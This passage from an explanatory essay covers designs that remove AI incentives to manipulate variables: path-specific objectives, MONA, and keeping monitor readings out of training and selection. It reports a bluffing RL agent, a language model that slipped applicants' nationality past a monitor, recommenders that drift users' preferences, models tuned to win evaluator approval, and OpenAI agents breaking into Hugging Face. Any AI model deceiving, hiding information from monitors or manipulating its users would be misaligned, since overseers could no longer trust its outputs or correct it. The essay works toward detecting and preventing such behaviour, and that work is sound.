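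Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated user with random preferences chose among the actions based on the model's predictions, and Hudson deliberately let the training process reward the model for influencing the choice. Without zero-sum training, predictions for the chosen actions became very accurate, but average accuracy across all actions soon fell sharply and the user's gains levelled off early. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy improved and the user did better.

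Hudson also tried to retrain a model that had already learned to manipulate. One method generated two slightly different predictions from the same model and made them compete, which reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for influence did. Competition against an exact copy did about as well as removing the reward, as expected, since those two methods adjust the model in nearly the same way.

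The main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Real predictors have different information, and the experiment with slightly different predictions tests that situation only in a toy setting. The theorem also allows some false predictions about actions that nobody takes. A decision-maker who needs those predictions to be accurate can choose at random among the actions she finds acceptable, which gives the predictors a reason to be honest about all of them. She must also describe the actions in enough detail, because if she asks only which restaurant to visit, the prediction may still influence what she orders there.

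Finally, the argument covers only predictors that try to maximise their own scores. Two copies of a model that always gave the same dishonest prediction would each score zero, as they would if both were honest. The scheme therefore depends on at least one copy changing its prediction to raise its own score.

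## Removing an agent's reason to change the variable

A decision rule can manipulate people even when its predictions are accurate. In the earlier example, the predictor correctly gives calm posts a click rate of 50 per cent and inflammatory posts 70 per cent. A rule that maximises clicks then picks the inflammatory posts, which get more clicks only because they agitate the user. The designer therefore has to change the objective. Farquhar and colleagues do this with a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through Z. The agent may still observe Z and respond to it, but it has no instrumental control incentive on Z, because influencing Z no longer raises its score.

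### Which variables need this treatment

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for delicate state, the parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They call the first property subtlety. A variable can be subtle because people disagree about how to rank its values, as with political beliefs, or because the designers don't trust themselves to write the ranking down. Sometimes they could write it down but not enforce it. If Z is the program that computes the agent's reward, an agent that tampers with the program can also delete the punishment for tampering. In other cases the obstacle is legal, since rewarding an agent for moving a share price may amount to market manipulation. Designers may also want a division of labour, much as judges are expected to apply the law and ignore its political consequences.

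The method also needs Z to be *stable*, so that unplanned side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Path-specific objectives therefore suit systems that withstand accidents but not attacks. Farquhar and colleagues compare a variable that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They also give an example from computer security, where making users type out a command such as "Delete my_repo" prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker.

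### Scoring an action as if Z had taken its default course

The designer first picks a default action, d, and works out how Z would have evolved if the agent had taken it. Call the result Z_d. The score of any action a is then

E[U(a, Z_d)] − E[U(d, Z_d)],

where U(a, Z_d) is the utility from taking action a while Z behaves as if the agent had taken d. The second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. An ordinary agent maximises E[U(a, Z_a)], in which Z responds to the action. The difference between E[U(a, Z_a)] and E[U(a, Z_d)] is what the agent gains by way of Z, and the path-specific objective leaves it out.

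Suppose calm posts are the default. The recommender then scores every post as if the user stays calm whatever she sees. Inflammatory posts score 0.40 and calm ones 0.50, so it shows her calm posts.

To define the objective, the designer removes the causal graph's arrows into later values of Z from the agent's actions and from anything those actions affect. No directed path then runs from an action through Z to the utility. The designer trains the agent on this altered graph, but the agent acts in the real world, where its actions can still affect Z. If the agent acts repeatedly, scoring each action also requires assuming a policy for the later ones.

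Koen Holtman gives a multi-step example in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's Alignment Forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A recommender picks a sequence of five posts and offers the user a link to each in turn. She follows a link to a cat post half the time and otherwise leaves the site. She follows her first panda link only 40 per cent of the time, but reading that post changes her opinion of pandas, and she then follows every later panda link.

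| Sequence | Expected clicks, opinion change counted | Expected clicks, opinion change ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

Cats yield an average of 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97 clicks per user. Pandas yield 5 × 0.4 = 2, because anyone who follows the first link follows all five. A recommender that ignores the change of opinion assumes that 40 per cent of the users who reach each link will follow it, so it estimates only 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66 clicks for pandas. It therefore shows cats and loses about one click per user.

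The path-specific objective does not count clicks gained by changing people's opinions, even when few would object to the change, such as becoming fond of pandas, because the designer has chosen not to specify which opinions are good. Holtman also points out that if every post available to the recommender changes opinions, it will change them however it computes its choice.

### Choosing the default

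A poor default can make the objective useless. Suppose an agitated user clicks on 45 per cent of calm posts, and the designer makes inflammatory posts the default. The calculation then treats the user as agitated whatever she sees, so the recommender has no control incentive on her mood. But inflammatory posts score 0.70 and calm ones 0.45, so it shows her inflammatory posts and she still ends up agitated.

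Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of setting the default. The last column of the table shows how they applied each one in a simulated recommender, where Z is the users' preferences.

| Default | How the designer estimates Z_d | When it works | In the simulated recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | Simulate how Z would evolve under a trusted policy | The designer can simulate the whole system well | Preferences evolve as if the recommender picked articles at random |
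| Baseline state | Apply a rule for how Z evolves from its present value | The designer knows how Z tends to change naturally | Each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step |
| Fixed state | Hold Z at its current value | The designer can record Z and expects it to change little | Preferences stay at their starting values |

They regard the baseline policy as the most principled choice and the other two as approximations. Whichever the designer uses, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, because such dependence would restore the control incentive. Forecasting Z from the agent's own policy would reproduce the ordinary objective.

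Several earlier proposals are special cases. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender using a frozen model of the user's preferences, which amounts to holding the state fixed. Others suggested protecting a reward function from tampering by asking what it would have become under a different policy.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short route, next to a river. Z is the person's position.

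| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, game ends | Reward 1, game ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, game ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and collects 10. Suppose the designer instead holds the person's position, Z, fixed when scoring the agent. If the person is on the path, the short way is worth nothing even if the agent pushes them off, so the agent takes the long way and collects 1. If the person is already in the river when the agent arrives, the short way is worth the full 10, and the agent takes it. The agent therefore conditions its choice on Z without seeking to change Z.

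The researchers also tested an agent that took a random action 10 per cent of the time. Sometimes it pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They judged behaviour with a second score that subtracts 11 for each push. The ordinary agent scored −1, the agent that took random actions 0.9, and the agent that never erred 1. In this game, a designer could have put the penalty in the reward, but the method is for cases where nobody knows how to write such a penalty.

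The agent doesn't pull the person out of the river either, because an agent with no reason to change Z has no reason to repair damage to Z, including damage it caused.

The choice of default matters here too. Suppose the person would have walked on a moment later, before the ice cream melted. With a fixed state, the agent expects the path to stay blocked and takes the long way. If it used a baseline state in which pedestrians move on, it could wait and take the short way without harming anyone.

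### The recommender experiment

For a larger test, Farquhar and colleagues used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, which has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The more a user likes a topic, the more likely she is to click on an article about it. Users who click become more loyal and return more often, and all users grow fonder of the topics they see. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as Z but left loyalty in the objective, reasoning that a recommender may legitimately win loyalty through good service.

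Each recommender learned from clicks in the ordinary way. The control incentive came from Krueger and colleagues' outer loop, which copied the best recommenders every ten steps, so the researchers changed only the score that loop used. The new score measured how well the recommendations would have done if the users' preferences had followed the default. The experiment therefore also tests whether a firewall can work when the incentive comes from selecting which models to keep.

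Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three defaults slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the baseline policy slowed it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and loyalty changed at about the same rate as before. The extra computation lengthened training by less than 15 per cent.

The drift still did not stop. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some, because the simulation makes users fonder of whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows each user the same topic more often, so it causes more drift than a random one even when it has no incentive to. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy moves each recommender to a different set of users at every step. This slowed both learning and drift at first, but later it made the recommenders more accurate, which increased the drift.

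The experiment therefore supports the narrow claim that one can remove the incentive with little loss. It can't show whether the remaining drift is acceptable, since nobody specified which preferences the users ought to have.

### The same operation in hiring and medicine

Nabi and Shpitser had already applied path-specific effects to predictors in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017), which defines discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute on the outcome along forbidden causal paths. In their hiring example, an applicant's gender is allowed to affect the decision through characteristics that matter for the job, but not directly. They quote an American court that asked whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

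Suppose an employer hires 30 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women. If it treated the women as if they were men, with their job-relevant characteristics unchanged, it would hire 22 per cent of them. The rule forbids the direct effect of gender, which is 22 − 18 = 4 percentage points, but allows the other 8 points of the gap, which come from differences in characteristics.

The calculation gives gender two values at once, "man" along the direct path and "woman" along the path through characteristics. A path-specific objective does the same with the agent's action, using the real action along the allowed paths and the default action along the paths through Z. The main difference is that the paths in the hiring example start at Z, whereas those in the recommender start at the action and some pass through Z.

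Nabi and Shpitser build a fair predictor by looking for a probability distribution in which the forbidden effect is zero or within chosen limits, and which is otherwise as close as possible to the real one. They then compute predictions from this "fair world". *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) builds on their account and also treats effects along unfair paths as constraints on the predictor.

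New applicants still come from the real world, so if a forbidden path runs through a fitness test, an applicant's own result contains part of the effect that the predictor should exclude. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) argues that the predictor must disregard the individual information in every variable that Z affects along a forbidden path. An employer that did this would also lose any information the test provides about an applicant's fitness.

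Medical researchers use path-specific effects to choose treatments. In *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018) studied HIV patients in Nigeria, who often stop taking a drug because it is toxic. The researchers looked for the treatment with the best chemical effect, holding adherence at the level it would have under an easy-to-take reference treatment.

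Suppose a new drug suppresses the virus in 90 per cent of patients who take it reliably, but only half of patients take it reliably. An older drug works in 80 per cent of those who take it reliably, and 90 per cent of patients do. If neither drug helps anyone else, the new one succeeds in 45 per cent of all patients and the old one in 72 per cent. Holding adherence at the old drug's level raises the new drug's figure to 81 per cent, so the path-specific policy prescribes the new drug. This is the right choice if the clinic can improve adherence by other means. If it can't, success falls from 72 to 45 per cent, because the new drug still lowers adherence even though the objective ignores that effect.

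### Estimating what would have happened

The designer needs to know U(a, Z_d), the result of taking one action while Z behaves as if the agent had taken another. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the designer generally can't learn this from experiments, except for effects over a single time step.

Suppose a good first recommendation makes a user stay longer on the site. The longer visit produces more clicks, which the objective should count. It also exposes her to more posts that change her opinions, which the objective should ignore. To score the recommendation, the designer needs to combine her clicks from a long visit with her opinions from a short one, but no experiment can give the same user both. Statisticians call a variable like visit length a "recanting witness". *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) uses the term for the graphical test of whether one can identify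 a path-specific effect.

Nabi and Shpitser argue that when the forbidden effect cannot be computed from the data, removing it requires further assumptions. For predicting reoffending, they would rather admit failure and wait for a better method than apply an improper correction that leaves the discrimination in place.

A designer with a simulator can avoid the problem by running the same simulated user twice with the same random draws and combining the results, which is why the recommender experiment was feasible. In the real world, she has to approximate. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate of Z_d removes the control incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on the action. But errors in the estimate can still lead the agent to choose badly.

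*Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) uses a different approximation in work on allocating kidneys from donors with hepatitis C. It draws a mediating variable's value from the distribution among similar patients who received the reference treatment, rather than using the value this particular patient would have had under that treatment. A recommender's designer could similarly draw a user's opinions from those of similar users who saw the default posts. The draw does not depend on anything else the treatment has changed, so no variable has to take two values for the same person.

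Blocking one mediator while leaving others open requires an extra assumption. Given the patient's characteristics, the effect along the open paths must not depend on what the blocked mediator would have been under the reference treatment. Dolmatov and colleagues call this a strong assumption and recommend such effects only where the blocked mediator is known to be weakly associated with the others.

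### When a correlated variable still counts

Armstrong and Gorman had already shown how a strong association can make the design fail. They consider a mobile game that chooses a new player's first opponent so that the player will spend more on weapons. One manipulative tactic is to match the player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses and concludes that the weapon was the reason. Here Z is the player's ranking of the weapons, and the designer tells the system to predict purchases as if the ranking had not changed.

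In the first version, the opponent carries either a plain longsword or a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. Either match teaches the player that swords are useful, but only the one with the flashy sword changes the ranking. Because the system holds the ranking at its original value, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword after either match. The design works here because the system gains nothing by giving the opponent the flashy sword.

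The second version replaces the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. Watching an opponent use a mace also teaches the player how to fight with one, so skill and ranking now change together.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's skill | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Unchanged | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Favours the mace | Mace |
| Mace, ranking held fixed | Mace | Unchanged | Never observed |

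The system needs the last row to score the mace match, but that row never occurs in its data. If it uses a model in which the purchase depends on the ranking, it predicts a longsword, and the design works again. But a model in which the purchase depends on skill fits the data equally well and predicts a mace, so a system using that model pushes the mace as if nobody had changed its objective.

A proxy effect can occur inside the firewall when two variables, such as skill and ranking, always change together. Suppose the mace match raises expected spending by $15. The data can't show how much of the $15 is due to skill and how much to ranking, so holding the ranking fixed removes only the share that the model happens to assign to it.

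Rare cases can make matters worse. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. If he is the only player who learned to use a mace without changing his ranking, the system will base its treatment of everyone on him.

In the comments, Everitt agreed that an agent without a control incentive on Z may still influence Z as a side effect, especially when Z and the utility are statistically dependent. He defended the concept as a description of the agent's instrumental goals, and he and his co-authors renamed it from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish such goals from side effects. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating Z. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties.

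Holtman found the example odd because it leaves out every other way an opponent can affect purchases, such as stealing the player's possessions so that he has to replace them. He would say that the design suppresses an incentive rather than removes it. If the designer is also worried about skill, she can hold it fixed as she does the ranking. But each variable she holds fixed makes the agent less able to pursue its objective, and if she fixes enough of them, it may do no better than picking opponents at random.

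Everitt's defence is correct about the causal graph, but it doesn't help a designer whose model has learned the wrong graph from data. Holtman's remedy works if the designer can name and measure the correlated variables. In some cases the designer could instead break the correlation. In the game, this could be done by truthfully telling a random half of the players that the two weapons are equally good. Some players who had faced a mace would then have the skill without the inflated ranking, which is the combination missing from the table. Doing the same for political opinions would be much harder.

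Holtman raises another practical problem. The recommender needs an accurate model of each user's original opinions, but one user's past clicks are too little data to build one. Developers therefore pool data from many users, which blurs the distinction between opinions before and after the recommendations. Learning from only one post per user would keep the distinction clear but discard most of the data.

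### Whether Z is stable

Even a perfect estimate would leave side effects. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user who, given her present views, would be most interested in content that would also radicalise her. A recommender that ignores changes in her views will show it to her because it is interesting. They count this as a failure of stability, and suggest that Armstrong and Gorman's analysis of correlated variables could help model such cases.

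A designer can prove that Z is unstable by finding one ordinary behaviour that damages it, as the random recommender did. Proving stability is much harder. Any manipulable variable is vulnerable to some behaviour, so stability is a matter of degree and depends on which behaviours are likely. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward. They also suggest it for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many competing sides. But a recommender may reach a user far more often than any campaign does, so past resistance to campaigns is weak evidence that these preferences would withstand a recommender.

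### Tests on deception and language models

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained an agent to play a signalling game against an opponent who wants to attack only if the agent is weak. The agent is strong 90 per cent of the time. It gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. The opponent attacks whenever the agent retreats, so a weak agent gets 2 points for defending deceptively and 1 for retreating honestly. An ordinary agent therefore learns to bluff. The path-specific version ignores its influence on the opponent, so only the point for suitable behaviour remains, and it retreats when weak.

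In the second game, the agent sees a hidden number and earns points only through the other player's guess. Usually it does best if the guess is right, but one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong guess. Once the researchers removed its influence on the other player, every policy scored the same and the agent learned nothing. A path-specific objective rules out informing people as well as deceiving them. Sahbane and colleagues got better results with a "shield", which checks each new policy for deception and keeps the old one if the new one fails. The shielded agent learned the best honest policy in both games. But the check tried every situation, which would be impractical in a large environment, and the method needs a safe policy to start from.

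*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, tests a related but less selective design on language models. It trains an agent only on the reward for its current step. Since this alone would make the agent short-sighted, an overseer adds a reward for actions that look useful for the future. The agent then has no control incentive on later states or rewards. A path-specific objective cuts only the paths through Z, whereas MONA cuts all the paths through later steps. However, MONA doesn't require the developer to draw a causal graph or estimate what Z would have been.

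One of their tasks resembles the invented lender's problem. A language model first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of her cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. The model could therefore decide more accurately by using nationality than by relying on the sign of cash flow alone.

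Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The rewrites passed this information on in a form that the monitor missed. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. The rewriting step no longer received any reward from the loan decision, so training did not encourage it to pass the information on.

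The monitor seems to have contributed little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. They suspect that the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before training.

The protection disappeared when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes. In this variant, the researchers scored each rewrite by passing it to a frozen model and checking the resulting loan decision. The trained model again learned to pass along nationality, because this scoring restores a path from the rewrite through the decision to the reward. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer before its outcome is known.

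This prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proposed the method for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of the time. Even then, the agent would still have an incentive to control the approval itself, and could raise its reward by persuading a human rater that a bad action will turn out well.

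## Keeping a monitor's readings out of training

Z here is a measurement that developers hold back so they can check how training went, such as a score on test questions the model has never seen, a human evaluator's approval, or a monitor's reading of the chain of thought. Training against a monitor can make its readings less informative, so the obvious firewall is to leave them out of the reward. But someone still has to decide which models to keep, and they usually use the readings to decide.

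### How selection brings the reading back

Developers commonly train several models and keep the best, go back to an earlier version when a score drops, or adjust settings such as the size of each training step. If they use the monitor's readings to make these choices, the final model depends on those readings, even though the reward doesn't include them.

Choosing the model with the best held-out score partly selects for luck. Suppose a researcher tests twenty models on 1,000 held-out questions, and each model can answer 70 per cent of such questions correctly. Chance typically moves a score by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the twenty will score about 72.7 per cent on average. That model is no better than the other nineteen, and its score will tend to fall back to 70 per cent on fresh questions.

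A monitor's blind spots cause a different problem, which fresh questions do not reveal. Suppose a fifth of training runs produce a model that misbehaves, and the monitor flags three quarters of these models but no clean ones. How strongly a pass indicates that a model is clean then depends on how the developer responds to a flag.

| Reaction to a flag | Share of final models that misbehave |
|---|---|
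| Ignore it | 20% |
| Discard the model and train a new one from scratch | 5.9% |
| Adjust the model until the flag disappears | 10% |

Of every 100 models, 80 are clean, 15 are flagged, and 5 misbehave without being flagged. A developer who discards flagged models and starts again will therefore end up with a misbehaving model 5 times in 85, however many times she restarts. The last row assumes that adjusting a flagged model fixes it two times out of three and otherwise only removes the flag. Of the 15 flagged models, 10 become clean and 5 still misbehave, in addition to the 5 that the monitor missed. The developer is still better off than if she had ignored the monitor, but a model that passes now has a 10 per cent chance of misbehaving, and the same monitor would flag none of the finished models.

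### Short-sighted learners under an outer loop

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed in experiments that selection can occur without anyone intending it. They call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the learner doesn't pick it up. Changing the training procedure can then reveal the incentive. Besides the prediction task described earlier, they tested this with a game in which an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows the agent's reward at each step.

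| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agents to count only the current reward, so a properly short-sighted agent should defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way almost always did.

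The researchers then added the same outer loop as in the prediction task. It ranked agents by their reward on the last step before each round of selection. On that step a habitual cooperator gets 0 and a habitual defector gets −0.5, so the loop copies the cooperator. Agents now often cooperated, although their reward and their short-sighted learning rule had not changed. The effect was stronger when selection happened more often and in larger populations, which contain more unusual agents for the loop to select.

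Cooperation emerged even when the loop ran after every step and so could not measure any later benefit. The researchers suggest that the loop was exploiting a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is now receiving the reward for that. They checked this using Q-learning without an outer loop. Since the agent's present move usually matched its previous one, its estimates mixed the benefit of cooperating with the benefit of having cooperated. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Removing selection therefore does not guarantee that a learner is short-sighted.

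The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different environment at every step. It worked better here than in the news recommender. An agent that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever agent arrives next, which makes the outer loop more likely to select that rival. If there are more agents than steps between rounds of selection, no agent returns in time to benefit from its own earlier moves. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, in which agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

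The researchers ran 20 trials of the recommender with the selection loop and 20 without it, using matching random seeds. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also sped up changes in both the mix of users and their interests, and the audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Among equally accurate recommenders, selection caused more drift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 per cent. Below that it caused less, so a developer who tested only weak recommenders would have missed the problem.

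Farquhar and colleagues gave the outer loop a path-specific score, which requires estimating what Z would have been otherwise. With a monitor's reading, a developer can more easily limit how much the people choosing the models learn from it.

### A holdout set that survives reuse

Statisticians have worked out how to do this for held-out data. A holdout set is data that an analyst keeps out of training and uses to estimate a model's accuracy. The first estimate is trustworthy because the model cannot depend on data that played no part in building it. Once the analyst changes the model in response to the score, the model is no longer independent of the holdout set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that analysts do this when they tune settings, decide when to stop training or compete on a public benchmark. An analyst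 can easily correct for the number of tests if she lists them all in advance, but not if each test depends on the results of previous ones.

Suppose an analyst wants to predict one coin flip from 10,000 others, with 10,000 cases for training and another 10,000 in the holdout set. The coins are fair and unrelated, so no method can be right more than half the time on new cases. She measures how often each coin matched the target in each set. She keeps the roughly 500 coins that matched at least 50.5 per cent of the time in both sets, or mismatched at least that often in both, and predicts the target by majority vote, reversing the votes of coins that tended to mismatch. By chance, each of these votes is right about 50.8 per cent of the time in the holdout set, and the majority is right about 63 per cent of the time. This makes the method appear to work, but it is still right only half the time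 on new cases.

Dwork and colleagues let the analyst use the training data freely but give her access to the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout. She can submit any quantity between 0 and 1 that can be averaged over the cases, such as whether a model's answer is correct. The program computes the average in both sets. If the two averages are close, it tells her only that. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it reports the holdout average with random noise added. After a fixed number of such reports, it stops answering.

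With a threshold of four percentage points, the program would return "close" for every one of the 10,000 coins, since a coin's averages in the two sets usually differ by less than one point. So the analyst would have to choose her coins using the training set alone. A vote of the best 500 would be right about 70 per cent of the time on the training data and 50 per cent on the holdout data. Because this gap exceeds the threshold, submitting the vote would use up one unit of her budget and return a figure near 50 per cent, the vote's true accuracy. Dwork and colleagues' own experiment also uses synthetic data. They modelled it on a simulation by the statistician David Freedman, in which choosing variables and fitting a regression on the same data produced apparently significant relationships where there were none.

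The noise works because it hides the contribution of any single case. Swapping one case in the holdout set for another would barely change the probability of the program's answers, a property called differential privacy. The analyst can't tailor her model to the quirks of the holdout set if the answers barely depend on them. Each answer still reveals a little about the holdout set, and this information adds up, so the program has a budget. Reporting a large gap uses more of the budget than a confirmation, because the analyst could not have guessed the gap from the training data. With a holdout set of n cases, the number of questions the program can answer safely grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of large gaps grows no faster than n².

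A second method in the same paper shows the value of a budget without any noise. Suppose a developer receives only k yes-or-no answers. There are at most 2^k possible records of what she has learned, and so at most 2^k different tests she might run next. If each test, fixed in advance, would mislead her with probability β, then

probability that the next test misleads her ≤ 2^k · β.

This argument is useless if she gets 1,000 answers that could each go either way, because there are 2^1000 possible histories. If she must stop at the third failure, there are at most about 167 million, or roughly 2^27. With 10,000 cases, a standard bound puts the probability that a holdout score is off by more than five percentage points at about 4 × 10⁻²² for a model chosen in advance. Even after multiplying by 167 million histories and 1,000 tests, the chance of any such error is below one in ten billion.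 Frequent passes reveal little about the holdout because they are expected.

These guarantees cover only errors due to chance in the choice of cases. They don't cover a monitor's blind spot, which will make it miss the same misbehaviour however large and fresh the sample. They also require the cases to come independently from one fixed population. Chains of thought don't meet this condition because each new model writes its own, though held-out test questions can. A developer can still apply the lesson by having someone else hold the reading and tell the training team only whether a model passed.

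### Approval from people the system has learned to model

A human evaluator's approval can lose its value before anyone selects on it. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a very capable system that designs a city's public transport. Its developers first run it on data from invented cities. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and figures. The developers must then decide whether to trust the system with the real city.

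Kumar and Garrabrant answer that this depends on whether the system models human judgement. If it doesn't, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. A system built to predict what people approve of will produce designs partly suited to winning approval, which is also what the developers use to check them. The audit is then less independent because it shares information with the output. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that the higher her mark, the less reliably it shows what she knows.

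Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 40 per cent of a system's designs are good, and evaluators approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Out of every 100 designs, they approve 36 good ones and 6 bad ones, so 86 per cent of approved designs are good. Now suppose the system has learned what impresses evaluators, and they approve 80 per cent of its bad designs. They then approve 36 good designs and 48 bad ones, so only 43 per cent of approved designs are good, just three points higher than the share among all designs.

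Leaving out the human model doesn't remove the problem entirely. If the developers spot a flaw during the audit, they will reject the design and debug the system. Over several rounds, this favours versions whose flaws the audit misses, much as in the last row of the table on flags. Kumar and Garrabrant think this outer-loop pressure is weaker, and so less worrying, than the pressure on a system that considers human judgement every time it produces a design. That is plausible for a team that debugs a system a few times a year. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest it would be less true of an automated loop that compares many candidates every few steps.

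Their argument is theoretical and hard to act on. They acknowledge that a transport system is for people, so its designer can hardly avoid modelling them, and that even abstract puzzles contain traces of whoever set them. Christiano had similar doubts about keeping a capable system ignorant of people. If the system has no model of what people want, somebody also has to specify each useful task precisely. For a transport system, it may help to measure things that don't depend on approval, such as journey times in a simulation the system didn't help build.

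### OpenAI's rules for monitor readings

OpenAI tightened its training procedures in 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The long-term aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought under the guidelines, so that monitors can continue to rely on it.

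This rule keeps the reading out of the reward. Enforcing it takes some care, since OpenAI's graders had already scored chains of thought by accident in the episode that Redwood Research reviewed. Even perfect enforcement would not prevent selection, and other parts of the guidelines deliberately make training depend on readings. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress, and live monitoring that can automatically pause a run.

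OpenAI has already made some decisions this way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs and evaluations. If a monitor reported a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. During training, OpenAI also evaluates how easy a model is to monitor.

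A complete ban on selection would forbid all of this. The developer would have to ignore the monitor even when it reported an attack, so there would be no point in having one. The risk depends on how often the reading influences a decision and what the developer does after a failure. A review that blocks a model twice in a year passes little information about the monitor into training, far less than changing the settings after every reading would. After an alarm, looking for the cause, such as a training task that rewards cheating, is safer than trying one change after another until the alarm stops.

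Developers sometimes have good reason to train on what a monitor found. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that OpenAI tried out internally. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI suspended access and built new evaluations from the failures. OpenAI found that improving the model on these evaluations also made it behave more safely in real use. This is better evidence than a higher score on the evaluations, because it comes from behaviour outside them. But once developers have used an evaluation to improve a model, a good score on it is weaker evidence that the model is free of other kinds of failure, so they need a reading that they did not use to improve it.

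A monitor's reading can also become less useful when nobody trains or selects on it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability, how well models reason without writing out their steps and how far they can control what they write. Better basic training and some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. So even a developer who has kept the reading out of both the reward and the choice of model has to check that the monitor still detects what it is supposed to in each new model.

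## Testing whether the firewall holds

A developer who has built a firewall still needs evidence that it works. Each available test checks for one way Z can govern the objective and may miss the others, so an auditor needs several. It makes sense to start with the one that requires the fewest resources.

### Changing Z alone

In the flip test, the auditor changes Z in one case, keeps every other input the same and reruns the system. If the decision changes, the system responds to Z. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) define influence the same way in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, where an input x influences a function f if there are values x₁, x₂ and y for which f(x₁, y) ≠ f(x₂, y). The auditor doesn't need to know anyone's real group, because she can try every value.

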